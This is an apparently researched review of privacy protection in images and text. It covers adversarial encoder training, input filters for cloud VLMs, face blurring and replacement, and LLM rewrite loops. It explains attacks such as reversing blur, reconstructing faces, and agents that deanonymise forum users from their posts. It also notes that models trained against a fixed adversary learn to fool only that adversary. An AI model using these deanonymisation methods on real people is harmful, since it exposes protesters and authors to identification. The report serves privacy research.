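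### Why the adversary has to be new

Ren and colleagues measured privacy with the same classifier they had used as the adversary during training. This probably makes the result look better than it is, because the encoder may have learned only to exploit that classifier's weaknesses. For example, it might make Alice look like Bob, and Bob like Alice, to that classifier. The classifier would then fail every time, but the encoder's output would still contain all the identifying information, and a new network could quickly learn to swap the names back.

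*Towards Privacy-Preserving Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a network could identify people in videos of 13 pairs of actors performing eight kinds of interaction. On the original video, the network identified the pair 98.87% of the time. Shrinking the frames 28-fold only reduced this to 90.28%, and cutting out the faces hardly reduced it at all, because the network could also identify the actors by their body shape and clothing.

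After adversarial training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained ten new networks to identify the actors from its output. They used the best network's accuracy as the privacy score. At their best setting, they report 82.3% accuracy for action recognition and 41.8% for identification. However, their appendix lists one of the ten networks at 50.6% for that setting, which should be the score by their own rule. The method roughly halved identification accuracy but left it well above the 8% or so expected from guessing.

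Even this result took an elaborate training procedure, which used up to 18 adversaries at once and penalised the encoder for whichever was most confident. The procedure also reset the adversaries to random weights every 100 steps, so that the encoder could not just learn to fool one fixed set. Without the resets, the best new network identified 64.2% of the pairs.

*SPAct* (Dave, Chen and Shah, 2022) removed the need for privacy labels, which are expensive to collect. Its adversary learns to tell whether two frames come from the same video, and its encoder learns to prevent this. This tends to destroy whatever stays constant through a video, such as faces, clothes and furniture, while the task head preserves the information needed to recognise the action.

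Action recognition barely changed, from 62.33% to 62.03%. New classifiers trained to predict personal attributes such as skin colour and gender dropped from 64.41 to 57.43 on a 100-point scale. When Dave and colleagues kept the adversary fixed during training, the attribute score dropped only to 62.2, which again shows how easily an encoder can evade a fixed adversary.

They found a similar pattern on 515 videos that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition*, labelled for attributes including gender, skin colour and nudity. Action recognition fell from 43.6% to 43.1%, and attribute prediction fell from 70.1 to 62.7. These tests did not measure whether anyone could identify the people, so they are less direct evidence on recognition than the actor-pair experiment.

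Testing with a new adversary can reveal an identity leak but can't rule one out, because a network with more data or a better design may identify people where ten others failed. The test is still far more informative than the failure of the adversary used in training. It also matches what an attacker would do, since anyone who can run the encoder can feed it photos of known people and train a classifier on the output.

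The same objective could train a face detector, with the box loss as *L*<sub>task</sub>. It should work better for face detection than for action recognition, because locating a face requires very little of the information that distinguishes one face from another. A general VLM is much harder to train this way, because its users also want it to describe a portrait to a blind person, say whether somebody looks upset, or find the man with the grey beard. Each of these tasks depends on details that help to identify people, so a high λ would make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and a low λ would leave much of the identifying information in place.

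### Controlling what goes in and out of the model

Even if the encoder keeps its knowledge of faces, software can filter the model's output before it reaches the user. The simplest filter lets through only boxes or masks. A user who asks "who is the man on the left?" gets four coordinates or an error message. The filter must also withhold any reasoning the model writes before its answer, since a name could appear there.

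Restricting a model's output to boxes isn't enough if the user can type anything, because a box drawn in response to a name can reveal who someone is. *SAKE* (2026), which connects names in a text to regions of a picture, instructs a model to study image-search results for a named entity, add what it already knows, and look for matching features in the original picture, such as a person's grey hair. The model then returns coordinates, or an empty list if the entity isn't visible. If a user supplied the protest photo and the name Jane Doe, coordinates could show which protester she is, and an empty list could indicate that she wasn't there.

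The software therefore has to restrict the request as well. It could offer a short menu, such as "all faces", "all people" and "all number plates", and turn the user's choice into a fixed instruction. If the instruction is fixed and the answer contains only coordinates, the user learns where the faces are but not whose they are, however good the model is at recognising people. The tool would be less flexible, since a photographer could no longer ask it to blur only the volunteer medics. Like refusal, this arrangement depends on the developer keeping the model on its own servers.

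A second approach hides people before the general model sees the picture. Zaree, Malayil and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs*, built a filter that runs on the user's side and sends only part of each image to a model in the cloud. Say a user asks what the green banner in the protest photo says. The filter works in four steps:

1. A detector uses the question to find the relevant region, here the banner.
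2. Other detectors separately list everything sensitive in the image, including faces, number plates, documents and text.
3. A small language model, which sees the question but not the image, estimates whether each type of sensitive content is needed for the answer. Here it should say yes to text and no to faces. For a type that is needed, the filter keeps only items that lie mostly inside the relevant region.
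4. The filter turns every pixel it has not chosen to keep black, including any face that overlaps the banner.

Zaree and colleagues tested this on 186 questions about 65 images. Where the answer didn't depend on a face, a face matcher could re-identify 98.9% of the faces in the unprotected images, but only 4.5% after filtering. Cropping to the relevant object left 57.4% identifiable, because that object often has a person in it. Filtering reduced accuracy on the questions only slightly, from 91.1% to 86.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 86.7% to 86.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A cruder filter that removed every sensitive item regardless of the question reduced face re-identification to zero, but both models then answered only about 30% of the questions correctly.

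The filter is less reliable at determining what must be seen to answer a question. Zaree and colleagues also wrote pairs of questions about the same sensitive item, one that required seeing it and one that did not. The filter handled both questions correctly in 69.6% of pairs. They examined 30 cases in which the filter had leaked private text unnecessarily, and 28 happened because it had wrongly classified the text as needed.

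A more basic limit is that the filter sends whatever a question requires, without checking whether the user ought to have it. Answering "Who is the man on the left?" requires the man's face, so a correctly working filter would leave it visible. The system protects bystanders from needless exposure but does nothing to stop a user who sets out to identify someone. A developer could change this by blacking out every face, whatever the question. The cloud model could still read banners and count people, but it couldn't describe anyone's expression.

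The cloud model isn't needed for a request to blur every face, because the local detector has already found the faces. A general model is useful only for requests that a detector can't interpret, such as the one involving the medics. If their armbands are enough to pick them out, the general model can do so with the faces already masked.

### Asking for a person by name

Newer segmentation models accept free text, which makes finding a person harder to separate from recognising them. With SAM 2, the predecessor of SAM 3, a user who wanted to blur Jane Doe recognised her and clicked on her, and the model outlined whatever was under the click. With SAM 3, the user can type a phrase instead, and if that phrase is her name, recognising her is left to the model. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes this change as turning segmentation from "a spatial interaction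 problem into a semantic inference problem".

One part of SAM 3 estimates the probability that the thing described is anywhere in the picture. Another scores how well each candidate region matches the description, assuming the thing is present. The model multiplies the two numbers to get each region's final score. If SAM 3 had learned to associate a senator's name with her face, it might give a 0.9 probability that she is in the photo and a 0.8 match to one woman, for a score of 0.72. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would outline her, which would amount to identifying her even though the output contains no words. For an unfamiliar name, the first number ought to be low, say 0.1, so the same match would score only 0.08 and the model would outline no one.

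It is unclear whether SAM 3 has learned many personal names. Carion and colleagues designed it for simple noun phrases such as "yellow school bus", not for names, but they took some of the training phrases from the text that websites attach to images, where people's names are common. One published example includes the phrase "the Malaysian Air Boeing 737-800", so proper names of other kinds were not all filtered out. For video, they describe removing phrases that refer to whole scenes, are too ambiguous to outline or already have plenty of examples. They don't list personal names, though a name might be removed as too ambiguous if an annotator didn't recognise the person.

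Their main test set doesn't settle the question either. Its seven parts cover general web and stock images, crowded scenes, attributes, common objects, food and drink, and sports equipment, but none focuses on named people. An easy, direct test would be to give the model group photos with the names of celebrities, of private individuals and of people who aren't in the picture, and count how often it outlined the right person. The model would sometimes be right by luck or because a name suggests a gender, so the groups should contain several people who look alike.

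Pointing to an example is safer than typing a name, at least by design. When a user draws a box around one dog, SAM 3 looks for every dog in that picture, not for other pictures of the same dog. A box around one face should likewise return every face. But Carion and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are ambiguous, because the user might want only dogs of the same breed.

A segmenter that has learned no names could still be part of a system that identifies people. Carion and colleagues show that a multimodal language model can handle complicated requests by passing simpler phrases to the segmenter SAM 3. If the language model recognises Jane Doe, it can prompt SAM 3 with "woman in red jacket". SAM 3 will then outline her without any information about who she is, so a developer who tests only the segmenter would not discover that the full system can identify people.

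Blocking names in the text box would stop the most obvious searches for a particular person, but not searches for "the mayor" or "the lead singer", which single out one person without a name. It might also reject harmless words that double as names, such as "rose" or "baker". Meta has released SAM 3's weights, so other people can run the model without the block. For a tool meant to shield protesters, a fixed menu and the option to click on a person cover most of what users need.

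## How well does blurring or replacing people stop them being identified?

A tool that shields the people in a photograph works in three steps. First, a detector draws a box around each face or body. The tool then turns the box into a **mask**, the set of pixels to change, either by using a segmentation model or by taking the whole box plus a margin. Finally, it alters those pixels. If the detector misses a face, the tool leaves it unaltered. If the mask is too tight, an ear or a hairline still shows, and if the alteration is too weak, software may still match the face to a name.

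The tool can alter the pixels in several ways:

- **Black-out** gives every pixel in the mask the same colour.
- **Blurring** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it.
- **Pixelation** divides the area into blocks and gives each block its average colour.
- **Synthetic replacement** generates a new face or body, usually in the same pose.
- **Adversarial perturbation** adds small changes, often too faint to see, that confuse face recognition software. Celona, Bianco and Schettini (2026), in *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism*, note that it often fails against software it was not designed for, and that people may still recognise the face.

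Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, built an elaborate system for replacing people in street photos. A detector outlines each person. A vision-language model then describes the person's pose, build and actions, but picks clothing colours at random instead of describing the real ones. An image generator uses the description to paint a new person in the same pose. The system also looks for number plates, and accepts a possible plate if the detector's confidence is at least 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a person. The lower threshold for plates makes sense because blurring part of a bumper by mistake does little harm, while missing a plate exposes the car's owner.

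### The cost of a missed face

A detector's **recall** is the share of faces it finds. If recall is 99% and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that a tool covers every face in a photo of 50 people is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

So about 40% of such photos would still show at least one face. The protest photo has two hundred faces, so the chance of covering everyone falls to about 13%, and the detector misses two people on average. To cover everyone in 99 out of 100 photos like this, the detector could miss only about one face in 20,000.

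In practice, missed faces tend to cluster rather than occur independently, because faces in the same photo share its lighting and focus. More photos are therefore fully covered than the formula predicts, but in others the whole back row may be exposed. Video is riskier, since one clear frame can be enough to identify someone. A user who checks the result before posting it will probably spot a missed face in a group of five, but not in a crowd of two hundred.

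Average recall can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 180 of the protesters belong to a group whose faces the detector finds 99.5% of the time, and 20 belong to a group whose faces it finds 94.5% of the time. Overall recall is still 99%, but the detector misses an average of 0.9 people from the large group and 1.1 from the small one, so a member of the small group is 11 times as likely to stay visible. A detector trained on few photos of people with dark skin, or of people in headscarves, could produce a gap like this. The people it misses would also stand out as the only clear faces in a blurred crowd. False match rates vary between demographic groups too, so a group could be both more exposed and more often wrongly identified.

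The best recent evidence on group differences covers only the alteration step. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Private?*, compared 12 ways of altering faces on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines privacy with image quality and usefulness. No method's score differed by more than 0.035 between women and men, or by more than 0.064 across seven ethnic groups. This suggests that the methods alter detected faces about equally well across these groups. However, the test set included only images in which software had detected exactly one face, so people whom detectors tend to miss were less likely to be included.

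### Using a VLM to decide what to hide

A conventional detector finds only the categories it was trained on, such as faces or number plates. A vision-language model (VLM) can follow an instruction such as "hide anything with a name on it", so it may be better suited to hiding the many other things in a picture that identify people.

In *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) present VisShield, which trains a VLM to find private text in images. No suitable training set existed, so they made one, called OPTIC. They used a program to print invented names, phone numbers, medical record numbers and other details on 20,000 images based on ordinary photos and medical scans, so they knew exactly where each item was. They also had two language models write 2,500 instructions, each defining what counts as private and giving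 examples. If an instruction mentions only names, the correct answer has boxes around only the names. Pairing images with instructions gives up to 50 million examples, but 100,000 were enough to fine-tune Kosmos-2.5, an existing model for reading documents.

On synthetic images, the predicted boxes matched the true ones closely, with an average overlap (the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover) above 0.9. The model could also follow new definitions. Given one example of a passport number, a type it had not seen in training, it scored about 0.89 on F1, which combines the share of items a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. But F1 for names and phone numbers fell from about 0.97 on the synthetic images to 0.72 and 0.70 on real, hand-labelled photographs, which is too low for a user to rely on without checking.

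Overlap is also an imperfect measure of protection. A box that covers nine digits of a ten-digit phone number has an overlap of 0.9 and leaves one digit visible, while a box that is slightly too wide can have the same overlap and hide the whole number. The same applies to faces, so a tool for hiding people should make boxes too large rather than too small.

*Beyond Blanket Masking* (Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues, 2025) looks at how much a tool needs to hide. Blind people use VLMs to read letters, labels and bank statements, but can't easily check whether a photo shows something private before they send it. Covering a whole bank statement would protect the user but also hide a customer service number they wanted to read. The paper's system finds the object, turns it upright, reads the text, sorts each piece by type and blacks out only the risky types. It takes its risk scores from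 5,906 news stories about identity theft, which record what kinds of information were exposed, what other information this led to and how much money people lost.

The system was tested on 1,028 photos that blind and low-vision people had taken of props, such as fake credit cards. Two annotators rated how well each method hid private information in 168 of the photos. Covering the whole object scored 4.2 out of 5, and covering only high-risk text scored 3.9. Covering only the text left about 26% more of the image visible than covering the whole object, and three VLMs were better at identifying the object, by 45 percentage points on average.

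Even the small drop in the average rating matters, because one exposed card number can do a lot of damage. In one failure, the system left the name on a partly visible credit card uncovered. In others, it left text uncovered that was too blurred for the model to interpret but that a person could still have read. The system is also weak on signatures and barcodes, and it cannot properly handle tattoos, which are often distinctive enough to identify someone in a crowd. Its risk scores count only financial loss, so it leaves a pregnancy test uncovered.

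General VLMs are much worse than conventional trained detectors at finding faces and bodies precisely. Aufschläger and colleagues tested a VLM pipeline that had not been trained for the task on 2,989 photos in which people had marked all the private content. It found 25.9% of the private pixels, while a conventional detector trained on similar photos found 78.0%. The VLM did especially badly on faces and bodies, partly because it zoomed in too far and lost the context. In *Unsafe2Safe* (Dinh and Jin, 2026), a VLM that only had to decide whether each photo needed anonymising missed 15% of those containing faces.

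Aufschläger and colleagues therefore recommend using trained detectors for faces and bodies, and VLMs for things that no fixed list covers. In 1,525 street scenes, adding a VLM to their system found 1,107 more items, mostly vehicle markings and signs. They did not check these against human judgement, so it is unclear how many would have identified anyone. Adding the VLM also doubled the processing time to more than two minutes per image.

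### Matching altered pictures to real people

The direct way to test an alteration is to try to identify people despite it. Aufschläger and colleagues did this with pedestrian photos taken by surveillance cameras. They trained a matching program on unaltered photos of 767 people, then gave it 1,400 unaltered photos of 700 other people and had it search for each person among 5,332 altered photos. The test imitates someone who has the original footage and wants to find the same people in a published, anonymised version.

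| Alteration | Right person ranked first | Right person in top five | Distortion (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 73.1% | – |
| Blur | 9.4% | 15.1% | 178.5 |
| DeepPrivacy2 (synthetic) | 8.6% | 12.7% | 59.7 |
| FADM (synthetic) | 33.4% | 52.9% | 33.3 |
| Aufschläger and colleagues' system | 16.9% | 31.0% | 20.4 |

FID measures how much a set of images differs statistically from the originals, so a lower score is better. Their system produced the most natural images, but the program ranked the right person first nearly twice as often as after blurring. DeepPrivacy2, an older tool that generates new faces and bodies, did better than blurring on both measures.

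None of these methods made people strictly anonymous. A random guess would pick the right person about once in 700 tries, so even 8.6% is around 60 times better than chance. The top-five figures matter too, because investigators usually work through a list of candidates. Aufschläger and colleagues acknowledge that acquaintances might still recognise people by pose and build, which the system is designed to keep.

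The test also used a fairly weak attacker, because the matching program had not been trained on altered images. Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) argue in *Fantômas* that this is a common flaw in such tests. An attacker can usually see that a face has been blurred and can adapt, either by altering the reference photos in the same way before comparing them or by trying to restore the original face.

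### Undoing the alteration

Blurring is easier to undo than it looks. For example, a simple blur might leave the first pixel in a row unchanged and replace each of the others with the average of its original brightness and that of its left-hand neighbour. A row with brightness values 10, 30, 50 and 70 would become 10, 20, 40 and 60. The blurred row still contains all the original information, so anyone who knows the rule can recover the pixels from left to right. The second is 2 × 20 − 10 = 30, the third is 2 × 40 − 30 = 50, and the fourth is 2 × 60 − 50 = 70.

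Pixelating the same row replaces each value with the average, giving 40, 40, 40, 40. Many other rows have the same average, so the original can't be calculated from the result. *Privacy Blur* (2025) draws this distinction between blurring and pixelation for real images. Ordinary software rounds its results when it blurs, which destroys some information, but the paper presents an attack that still approximately reverses the blur. Pixelation with large enough blocks resists reversal.

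Pixelation doesn't guarantee anonymity. An attacker with photos of several suspects can pixelate them and see which best matches the pixelated image, without restoring the original face. A neural network trained on many faces can also fill in missing detail, such as inferring the colour of one eye from the other. Todt and colleagues call this **reconstruction**, as opposed to **inversion**, which directly undoes the operation. A reconstructed face may look convincing and still be wrong, which could lead investigators to an innocent person.

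To test how widespread the problem is, Todt and colleagues trained a network to reverse 15 different alterations. Their attacker needs to be able to use an anonymising tool, but doesn't need to know how it works. If a website blurs faces in uploaded photos, the attacker uploads thousands of clear photos of other people, collects the results, and trains a network to turn each altered photo back into its original. The researchers used photos of 4,500 celebrities for training and 300 others for testing.

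In the tests, 11 of the 15 alterations were at least partly reversible. Averaged across all 15, face recognition software identified the right person in 49.2% of the restored images. This average somewhat overstates how well the attack would work against a well-chosen tool, because three of the methods, such as shuffling blocks of the image, are inherently reversible. The test photos, chosen as a worst case for the anonymiser, were also sharp and well framed, so they contained more to recover than a small, dark face at the back of a protest would.

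These conditions explain why results for blurring vary so much. Software matched only 9.4% of the blurred pedestrians, but Aufschläger and colleagues cite another test in which an attack designed to undo blur identified 95.9% of blurred celebrity portraits. To judge whether blurred faces are safe from identification, a user therefore needs to know how strong the blur was and how much detail the original contained.

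Synthetic replacement overwrites most of the face, but traces of the original can survive in the new one. *HYDRO* (2026) removes them by adding a little random noise to the generated face and having a second model clean it up. An attacker would need the exact noise to recover the original. The second model also receives the person's face embedding with its sign reversed, which steers the result away from their real appearance. The protective tool therefore has to include a face recogniser to compute the embedding, which plain blurring does not need.

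Some tools are designed to be reversible. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) describes an earlier method, G2Face, that hides the original face inside the altered image so that someone can restore it later. This might suit a hospital that needs to return to a patient's record, but it is a poor choice for protesters, because a court could order anyone able to restore the faces to do so.

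An attacker may not need to restore a face if a VLM can recognise the person anyway. In an early study, *The Phantom Menace*, Caldarella, Mancini and colleagues (2024) found that VLMs revealed people's identities even when developers had used anonymised images to connect the image encoder to the language model and to fine-tune the result. The likely reason is that the encoder had already learned the faces. They also concluded that blurring was not enough, and that the surrounding scene made little difference. Current models are far more capable, and some use the scene, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of its present size.

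### What privacy costs in usefulness

The details that make a picture useful are often the ones that identify people. A researcher studying emotions needs facial expressions, and a company training self-driving cars needs realistic pedestrians. Most new methods therefore try to remove identity while keeping everything else.

Wei and colleagues' comparison suggests that altering faces rarely stops people being identified. They applied adversarial and synthetic methods to 99,928 images of 2,069 people, then used three modern face recognition systems to try to match the results to the originals. With the threshold set to accept one stranger in a thousand, only three of the 12 methods prevented a match for most faces (93% to 96%). Seven succeeded on at most 27%, and two on none. Some of the methods had been designed to fool older recognisers. That is a serious weakness for published photos, because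 they stay online while recognition software improves.

Two of the three successful methods add small perturbations, so a colleague or neighbour could probably still recognise the person. The third, CIAGAN, replaces the face, but it had the lowest image quality of the 12 methods and often failed to preserve the position of the eyes and mouth.

Wei and colleagues combine privacy, image quality and three kinds of usefulness into one score with a harmonic mean, which falls towards zero if any part does. A method that adds synthetic eye make-up shows why this matters. It scored 0.012 for privacy, 0.524 for quality, and 0.960, 0.941 and 0.931 for usefulness. The ordinary average is 0.67, which sounds respectable for a method that protects nobody. The harmonic mean is

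$$\frac{5}{\frac{1}{0.012}+\frac{1}{0.524}+\frac{1}{0.960}+\frac{1}{0.941}+\frac{1}{0.931}} \approx 0.06$$

The best of the 12 methods scored 0.607. Wei and colleagues didn't test black-out or blurring, so their results show only that it is hard to hide a face while keeping its details.

A user posting a protest photo can usually accept a much greater loss of facial detail. The photo has to show how many people were there and what their banners said, but not their expressions, so blacking out faces is probably the best choice. Further evidence for this comes from a 2024 experiment by Stenger and colleagues, summarised in *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher, 2026), in which blacking out the face gave the strongest protection. Faces replaced by DeepPrivacy2 were 22 times as likely to be re-identified as under random retrieval.

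In their own experiment, Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher measured how useful photos remain for image search after the faces are altered. They searched a collection of celebrity photos before and after altering the faces, and scored how closely the two sets of results agreed. Agreement was 73.2 out of 100 after pixelation, 67.3 after blurring and 31.0 after black-out. The high scores are useful to someone running an image archive, but they also call for caution, because a pixelated photo still resembles its original closely enough for software to group it with mostly the same photos.

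Synthetic replacement can also misrepresent who was present. When Dinh and Jin ran DeepPrivacy2 on a set of photos, the share of people whom a vision-language model labelled as White fell from 80% to 57%. That may not matter in training data, but it would make a news photo of a protest a false record.

### What remains when the face is gone

Even a perfect black patch covers only the face. After faces in the celebrity photos were blacked out, a classifier could still predict gender with about 85% accuracy, presumably from hair, clothes and background. Wu and colleagues had already shown, using video, that software could tell actors apart by body and clothing even when their faces were cut out. Aufschläger and colleagues point to matching systems that also use gait and carried objects, and some that rely on pose and still work after people change their clothes.

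For a protester, clothes are probably the most immediate risk. If a photo blurs the protester's face but shows a distinctive jacket, anyone can match it to someone else's photo from the same afternoon that shows both the jacket and the face. Covering the whole body hides the jacket, but on video the person's height and way of walking may still be visible.

Text is another common clue to identity, and tools designed for faces and bodies mostly ignore it. Dinh and Jin measured how similar the readable text in a picture was before and after anonymisation, on a scale where 1 means unchanged. On photos of indoor scenes, the score was 0.87 for DeepPrivacy2 and 0.21 for their own system, which uses a VLM to find anything private and an image editor to rewrite it. However, a program trained on the rewritten photos recognised 80.7% of unaltered scenes correctly, compared with 83.9% for one trained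 on the originals.

A street sign or a shopfront can also show where someone was, which may be enough to identify them if the picture was taken at their home. Jin and Li (2026), in *VeilLens*, tested a tool that looks for such clues and alters them. Gemini 3.1 Pro could locate 40.2% of the test photos to within half a kilometre before they were altered, and still located 14.6% afterwards.

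## Does anonymising a text require the ability to identify its author?

A program can mark names, addresses and phone numbers in a text without working out who wrote it, just as a face detector can find faces without recognising them. But details that look harmless individually can together reveal the author. So far, the most effective way to find those details has been to have a model try to infer the author's traits or even identity.

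### Marking names and numbers

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open model that masks personal details in text. It is a token classifier, meaning it labels each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of writing a reply. OpenAI lists eight categories: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and "secrets" such as passwords. In OpenAI's example, the model masks the names, email address and phone number in a business email. It also masks a product's launch date, which doesn't identify anyone.

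For each of the eight categories, a label marks a token as the beginning, inside or end of a private passage, or as the whole of it. With one more label for "nothing private", this gives 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels, according to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026). The model scores all 33 for every token, and a decoding step then picks the best valid sequence, so the inside of a name can't appear without a beginning. Because the model can choose only from these labels, it can't name an author, however a user words the request.

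As with a face detector, this limits the output rather than the network. OpenAI made Privacy Filter by replacing the output layer of a text-generating model and published the weights, so other people could attach a different output layer. The ordinary output can also be misused, since marking every phone number in a set of leaked emails produces a list of them.

On a large synthetic benchmark, Privacy Filter detected 98% of the private tokens, and 94% of the tokens it marked were correct, for an F1 of 96%. On a set of invented medical and legal questions, its F1 was only 54.5%, partly because that dataset counts only the author's own details as private. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the set's training examples raised F1 to 96.2%. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an outside evaluation on 32 datasets, found that GPT-4o, an older general model, did better than Privacy Filter on medical, legal and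 financial text.

The filter depends heavily on nearby words. De Bourcy and colleagues report that it found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before them, but 32% when they stood alone. It also performed poorly when a writer introduced a code word for an account number and gave the number much later.

OpenAI states that Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool". By design, it often keeps context only loosely tied to a person, which can be enough to identify someone.

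### Clues that are not names

Suppose the protester posts this under the blurred photo:

> I had thirty essays to mark and bell practice at seven, so I only meant to watch the march from the steps of Harwick town hall.

The post contains no name, but it suggests that the author is a teacher who rings church bells in Harwick. Say this invented town has 20,000 people, including 200 teachers and 12 bell-ringers. The job alone leaves 200 candidates, and the hobby alone leaves 12. If teachers are no more likely than anyone else to ring bells, the chance that none of the other 11 ringers is a teacher is

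$$0.99^{11} \approx 0.90$$

The post probably describes only one person, and anyone with a list of the ringers could identify them. Masking "Harwick" would help, unless the photo shows the town hall. Removing the mention of either the essays or the bell practice would also help a lot, but a program can't select those phrases for removal unless it can infer what they reveal.

Some clues are much less direct. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) quotes a comment by someone who had walked past to see the "left shark thing" live after their final exams. The phrase refers to a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl, so a reader or model that recognises it can infer that the commenter lived in Glendale, Arizona. A tool that looks for place names would miss this clue.

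In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing anonymisers handle such clues. They generated texts about fictional people with combinations of traits taken from US census data, ran the texts through a range of anonymisers, and had GPT-4.1 guess the traits that remained. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough traits to have a better than one in five chance of picking the right person out of the US population. When the texts only implied the traits, the model re-identified 32% of people before anonymisation and an average of 28% afterwards.

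### Guessing and rewriting in a loop

Staab and colleagues proposed a method called **adversarial anonymisation**, which uses a model's ability to draw such inferences to protect the author. It works in rounds:

1. A language model reads the text and guesses the author's traits from a set list, explaining which clues it used. For the Harwick post, it might guess "teacher" from the essays.
2. A second model, which can be the same one with different instructions, receives the guesses and rewrites the phrases behind them. "Thirty essays to mark" might become "some work to finish".
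3. The guesser tries again, seeing only the new version. The loop ends when it can no longer infer any of the traits, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The test used 426 profiles made up of real Reddit comments and covered eight traits: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the known traits correctly from the original comments. Microsoft's Azure masking tool reduced this to 66.3%, and five rounds of the loop reduced it to 41.6%. For the author's city, accuracy was 24.6% after Azure's masking and 1.3% after three rounds of the loop. In a study, 50 participants also found the rewritten texts much more readable than the masked ones.

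Some of the remaining correct guesses came from stereotypes rather than evidence. A model may guess that someone discussing shades of lipstick is a woman, and it will usually be right even if the rewriter has removed every direct reference to the author's sex.

The best evidence that the guesses help comes from a comparison in which GPT-4 rewrote the comments without seeing any guesses. Five rounds of this protected authors less well than two rounds of the full loop, and after five rounds of each, accuracy differed by about ten percentage points.

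The guesser also has to look for the right details. Krčo and colleagues ran the loop on texts that stated personal details plainly, and GPT-4.1 could re-identify everyone in the original texts. Re-identification fell to 2% when the loop had a complete list of the details to hide, but only to 44% with a random five of the 15 details and 56% with a generic list from a standard masking tool. Hobbies are not among the eight traits Staab and colleagues' guesser looks for, so their loop might leave the bell practice in the Harwick post.

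### Later versions of the loop

*Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) presents a version called RUPTA, which tries to keep the text useful for a particular task. On celebrity biographies, its guesser lists people the text might describe, rather than only their traits. The system is given the subject's identity and checks whether that person is on the list. If so, the guesser identifies the clues that led to them, and a rewriter removes those clues. Once the person is off the list, the rewriter tries to restore useful detail without putting them back on it.

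Yang and colleagues anonymised celebrities' biographies and tested whether a classifier could still tell each person's occupation. It was right 96.0% of the time after RUPTA and 92.0% after Staab and colleagues' loop. A language model could still identify almost the same share of the people after either method, 52.7% after RUPTA and 52.9% after the loop. Both shares are over half, but a celebrity's biography is unusually hard to anonymise.

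In *IncogniText*, Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024) planted false clues in texts instead of only removing true ones, so that the guesser would reach a chosen wrong answer, for example that a middle-income author was poor. Correct guesses fell from 71.2% to 7.2%, but only to 43.2% when the researchers reran Staab and colleagues' method with the same small model. Users may accept a false income in a forum post, but false details would be a serious problem in a protester's account of what the police did. False details might also point to another real person.

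The newest version runs on the user's own computer. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained one model with 8 billion parameters to rewrite the text, guess the author's traits and judge whether the meaning had survived. On their main test set, a separate, stronger model correctly guessed 62.0% of traits from the original texts, 26.0% after GRASP and 36.5% after the original loop with Claude Haiku 4.5. GRASP preserved somewhat less of the meaning than the original loop did.

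Training rewarded the rewriter for preventing any confident guess about the author, right or wrong. When training penalised only correct guesses, the rewriter learned to disguise clues just well enough to mislead the guesser used in training, and a stronger model recovered more of them. Image encoders trained against a fixed adversary have the same weakness.

### How well models can now name authors

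Guessing someone's job is only part of identifying them, but AI agents can now often do the rest by searching the web. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, usernames and links that would lead straight to them. An agent then used the summary to try to find the person online. It named 226 of the 338 (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, for $1 to $4 per profile.

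The summaries no longer contained direct identifiers, so the experiment shows how much identifying information can remain after a tool has masked them. It probably overstates the risk to an average user, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide and may reveal more about themselves.

In a second test, Lermen and colleagues started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Their system worked in four steps:

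1. A model extracted biographical details from each person's posts or profile.
2. The system turned these details into embeddings and found the 100 closest candidates.
3. Language models compared those candidates and chose the likeliest match, if any.
4. The system returned a match only if a model's confidence in it was high enough.

At a confidence threshold where 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the people, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. Embeddings alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the models' comparisons.

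A long posting history makes identification much easier. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two separate profiles and tried to match them. With 90% of their proposed matches correct, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A loop that rewrites one post at a time can therefore leave someone identifiable from a hundred posts taken together.

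Interviews can be just as revealing. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, with some details redacted. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 that appeared to discuss published work and used a model with web search to look for it. Li linked six to specific publications, each in about four minutes and for less than 50 cents. Some of these were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee outright.

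The scientists in these interviews were identifiable by their research projects, and removing the projects from the transcripts would have removed much of what they had to say. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify the participants in 33 of the interviews and judged that they had correctly identified nine, though they could not fully verify the matches.

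### What a refusing model cannot do

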